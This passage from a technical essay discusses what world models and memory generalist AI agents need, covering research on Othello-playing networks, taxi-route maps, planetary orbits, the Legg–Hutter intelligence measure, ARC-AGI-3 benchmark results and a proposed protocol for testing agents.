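### What the agent's memory has to contain

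The theorem concerns an agent in one fixed environment, but a universal agent has to find out which environment it is in. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies this case. Suppose two worlds look the same at a fork in the road, but the agent should go left in one and right in the other. With the same memory in both, it would choose in the same way, so an agent that does well in both must remember something that tells them apart.

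They also calculate how different the memories must be. Suppose the agent always reaches the fork after ten steps, the wrong turn earns 1 less reward than the right one, the discount is 0.99, and the agent falls short of the best possible value by at most 0.05 in each world. The probability distributions of its memory in the two worlds must then differ by at least 0.89 in total variation (1 means no overlap). If the allowed shortfall is 0.5, the bound drops to zero, because the agent could stay within it by tossing a coin at the fork.

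The memory only has to separate worlds that call for different actions, so it need not hold a complete model. Yamin and colleagues prove that we can decode the local rules if the memory is also good enough to predict the value of each action for a rich set of one-step goals. As with the choice of representations, this is because a state that preserves the values for every possible reward also preserves the probability of every possible percept.

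### Probing networks that play Othello

The recovery theorem relies only on the agent's behaviour, but other researchers have looked for world models inside networks. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello until it could predict legal moves. They gave it no description of the board. They then trained small networks, called probes, to read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When they edited that activity as if a disc had changed colour, the predicted moves changed to match the new position.

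Editing the network's internal state is a more convincing test than reading it with a probe. A probe that recovers the board correctly may be computing part of it, and Richens and colleagues warn that it can be unclear whether the world model is in the network, the probe or the two together. If an edit changes the network's own predictions, that is evidence that the network uses the information.

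Even when the board can be read from a network's internal state, the network may still predict poorly in unusual positions. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa and colleagues (2024) tested two of the Othello networks, one trained on artificially generated games and the other on championship games, by replacing some of their predicted moves with other legal ones. The network trained on artificial games still produced almost perfect games, while the one trained on championship games failed immediately. Good players avoid most legal moves, so their games show only a small part of what the rules allow.

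This matters to a planner, which spends most of its time considering actions that no expert would take.

### Street maps that do not fit together

Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in New York City. A network that has learned the street map should allow the same continuations after any two routes that end at the same intersection, because the same streets lead on from there. The researchers tested this on pairs of such routes.

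A network trained on random routes scored 100% on a test of only the next turn, but 50% on a test of longer continuations. All the networks trained on the city's streets did badly on the second test.

A network can predict which streets are open very well even if its map of the city is poor. In a square grid of 1,000 by 1,000 crossings, all four directions are open at 99.6% of the crossings, so a network that always predicts four open streets is right nearly everywhere, although it has no idea where it is. The routes "north, east" and "east, north" from the same starting point end at the same crossing. If a network allows three more blocks to the north after one route but only two after the other, it is behaving as if the routes ended at different crossings. A map drawn from its answers would show the same place twice, with different streets leading out of it.

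Such errors barely affect the average loss, because most journeys don't depend on them. They matter when an agent takes an unusual route, detours around a closed street or combines parts of two journeys into a new plan.

### Orbits without gravity

A network can also make consistent predictions without having learned the mechanism that produces them. Vafa and colleagues tested for this mechanism in a transformer trained on the paths of planets (*What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, 2025). They gave the trained network a small amount of data on a new task, such as predicting the force on a planet, and observed how it generalised. A network that had learned Newton's laws should be able to predict the right force everywhere from a few examples.

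The network predicted the paths very accurately but got the forces wrong. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted its predicted forces, they found a nonsensical law instead of Newton's. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that the gravitational forces failed to emerge even with a network the size of GPT-2 and 20 billion tokens of training data.

That study compares the network to Kepler, who described the shape of the orbits, rather than Newton, who explained them with a force. Both descriptions predict where a planet will be tomorrow. But if the star's mass doubled, the force would double, and we could calculate the new path immediately from Newton's law. Someone who knew only the shape of the old orbit would have to observe the new one.

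The network has a world model in the sense Richens and colleagues use, because it accurately predicts the next state, but not in the sense the orbit study uses. The two findings are compatible, and which sense matters depends on whether the agent's environment will change. The orbit study offers some evidence for this, since networks that came closer to the true mechanism also performed better when the researchers retrained them for new tasks that depended on that mechanism.

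### The Legg–Hutter measure

To measure generality, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed calculating, for any agent, the average that AIXI maximises:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V_\mu^\pi.$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of $\mu$. No agent can score higher than AIXI, so Genewein and colleagues describe universal AI as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

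The weights strongly favour simple environments. An agent that earns full reward in a single 10-bit environment gets about 0.00098. An agent that earns full reward in a hundred 20-bit environments gets about 0.000095 in total, about a tenth as much.

This sum is incomputable for the same reasons as AIXI's sum over programs. We could estimate a similar quantity by running the agent in environments generated from random programs. A thousand of them would be enough to estimate the average to within about 0.02. But an environment with a weight of $2^{-20}$ has about a 0.1% chance of appearing among them, so the estimate would depend almost entirely on very simple environments. The agent could also do badly in a particular complicated environment with little effect on the estimate, just as a low average log loss does not rule out severe errors in rare environments.

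The choice of universal machine causes a deeper problem, because some choices let a trivial agent score almost as high as any agent can. Given any universal machine $U$, we can build another in which the program "0" runs an environment where pressing button 7 always earns full reward and anything else earns nothing. A program that starts with ten ones runs the rest of its bits on $U$, and all other programs print nothing. The new machine is still universal because it can run everything $U$ can. But the button-7 environment has a weight of ½, and all the others together have a weight of at most $2^{-10}$. An agent that only presses button 7 therefore scores at least 0.5, while no agent can score more than about 0.501.

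The machine is contrived, and most people would reject it, but the definition doesn't rule it out. The score therefore depends on a judgement about which environments should count as simple. The same freedom to choose a machine allows some universal priors to trap AIXI.

### ARC-AGI-3

The designers of a practical benchmark make that judgement openly when they choose its environments. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of games made to be easy for people and hard for AI. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, lists exploration, planning, memory and working out the goal among the abilities the games are meant to test.

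Besides the grid, the agent receives a list of available actions, such as moving in four directions, clicking on a cell or undoing a move. The agent has to find out for itself what these actions do and how to complete a level, as *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) describes. Later levels of a game keep its basic rules but add new ones, so the agent has to reuse what it learned earlier.

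*VISTA* (2026) explains how the score compares the agent's number of actions with that of people playing for the first time. If people need 20 actions for a level, an agent that also needs 20 gets full credit. An agent that needs fewer can get up to 115%, one that needs more gets partial credit, and one that does not finish gets nothing. Later levels count for more, and the share of levels completed limits the total score for each game.

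Counting actions makes it harder to win by trying everything. In an earlier preview with six games, the number of actions only broke ties. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) calculates that the preview's limits allowed an agent up to 96,000 steps per game, enough to search systematically with little understanding of the game.

People can solve every environment in the benchmark. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness (a harness is the software that connects a model to the games). On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. ARC Prize uses the 62.7% score to compare it with other models.

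These results are strong evidence that trained networks can learn an unfamiliar environment by acting in it, but they cover a narrow set of environments. The agent needs no camera or microphone, and people designed the games for other people to solve, whereas the Legg–Hutter measure doesn't favor environments that people find natural.

### Is the ability in the network or in the harness?

GPT-6 Astra's two scores differ by 37 points, although the network was the same. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?*, a harness controls the context and memory, provides tools, organises planning and decides how often to call the model, and the benchmark specifies none of this.

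Memory alone could make a large difference. One grid has 4,096 cells, so at one token per cell, a window of a million tokens holds 244 grids. A long game can easily produce more, and what is kept then depends partly on the harness.

One could argue that the ability is in the network because context management contains no knowledge of the games. On this view, the better harness only keeps the network's earlier conclusions available to it. The improvement from 0.5% to 62.7% also came mainly from better networks.

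One argument for the opposite view is that Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker network, scored higher with the added structure of OPINE-World than GPT-6 Astra did on the standard harness, although the comparison is rough because the test conditions differed. Another is that a person doesn't need an engineer to organise their memory for each new kind of game.

I don't expect a single answer to how much the network and the harness each contribute, because the effect of one can depend on the other. To find out how they interact, we need at least four results, from an older and a newer network, each tested with a plain and an elaborate harness. Suppose that with the plain harness, the older network scores 1% and the newer one 60%. If the elaborate harness raises those scores to 2% and 95%, it mainly helps a network that is already strong. If it raises them to 70% and 95%, it supplies much of what the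 older network lacked.

Even this comparison is hard to control. *VISTA* tested a harness for visual reasoning on the 25 public games with two models, and ran each model through its developer's own command-line program. Any difference between the models' results may therefore come partly from the programs.

A builder needs to know how well the agent will work in the next environment. If the harness is the same for every game, any improvement it brings should carry over to other games of the same kind. But if engineers adjusted it after studying the public games, it probably contains some of their knowledge of those games, and only tests on games they have never seen can show how much.

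### A test protocol

A builder can combine these methods into four rounds of tests. It helps to decide on the environments, the limit on actions and the scoring rule before the first run. It also helps to repeat each run several times, because one lucky discovery early in a game can change the rest of the game.

**Held-out environments.** The people who build the agent should not see the test environments. These should include whole families of games that are missing from training, since new levels of a familiar game are a much weaker test. The agent should at least outperform a random player and a systematic search, and its results should be judged against those of first-time human players. The test also needs many environments, because an agent that succeeds in all of 30 independent ones could still have a failure rate of about one in ten.

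In some runs, the builder should give the agent the rules in writing. *DiG-bench* (2026) compares play with and without the rules. It also describes text versions of five ARC-AGI-3 games, made to see how hard the games are without the visual part, though these versions could not reproduce puzzles whose logic is spatial. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time with the rules and 40% without them, its weakness is in discovering rules. If an agent fails even with the rules in a text version, poor planning is the more likely cause.

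Once the agent plays well, a tester can change one rule without telling it. For example, the tester might swap two buttons or close a street on the agent's usual route. The tester then counts the actions the agent needs to recover and compares that count with the number a fresh agent needs to learn the altered game from scratch. If the two numbers are about equal, the agent did not reuse the parts of its model that were still correct.

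In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of such changes must have learned a causal model. The LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition: to keep control of an outcome when anything may be disturbed, the agent has to know what causes it, what causes those causes, and so on. An agent can reach every ordinary goal without this knowledge. Suppose a lamp and a bell always come on together. The agent can predict both perfectly without knowing whether the lamp sets off the bell or the bell switches on the lamp. The tester can check which it has learned by unscrewing the lamp and seeing whether the agent still expects the bell to ring.

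A tester can test the agent's memory by changing something that is not visible on the screen. For example, the tester can set up two versions of a game that look the same at a decisive moment but require different actions, and check that the agent's internal state differs between them.

The next test keeps the rules and changes only the agent's goals, with no further practice. The new goals should include some that no recorded player pursued. For the few transitions on which success depends, the tester can add the either-or goals of Richens and colleagues and compare the probabilities implied by the agent's choices with measured frequencies. The tester should also test the same transition in two ways and check that the implied probabilities agree. If the choices between "at most $k$" and "more than $k$" imply a probability of 0.3, and the choices between runs of successes and failures imply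 0.1, the agent is not acting on a single consistent model.

A poor result here does not prove that the agent lacks a world model. Richens and colleagues note that an agent may know its environment and still choose badly because of planning errors. Probing its internal activity can help distinguish a missing model from poor planning.

In the last round, the tester removes or replaces one part of the agent at a time while keeping the budget of actions and computation the same. The tester can restrict the memory to the latest frame, replace the planner with the network's first guess, remove the explicit simulator, or replace the special harness with the common one. The remaining parts may depend on output that is now missing, so the tester should let them adapt before the test.

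Removing one part at a time can also hide a part's importance. If an agent keeps the same facts in a notes file and in a long context, removing either one may do no harm, while removing both may make it fail completely. The tester should therefore also remove related parts together. Replacing a part with a perfect version, as Lehrach and colleagues did with their game models, shows how much improving that part could help. If giving the agent the true rules barely improves its score, a more accurate world model would help it little.
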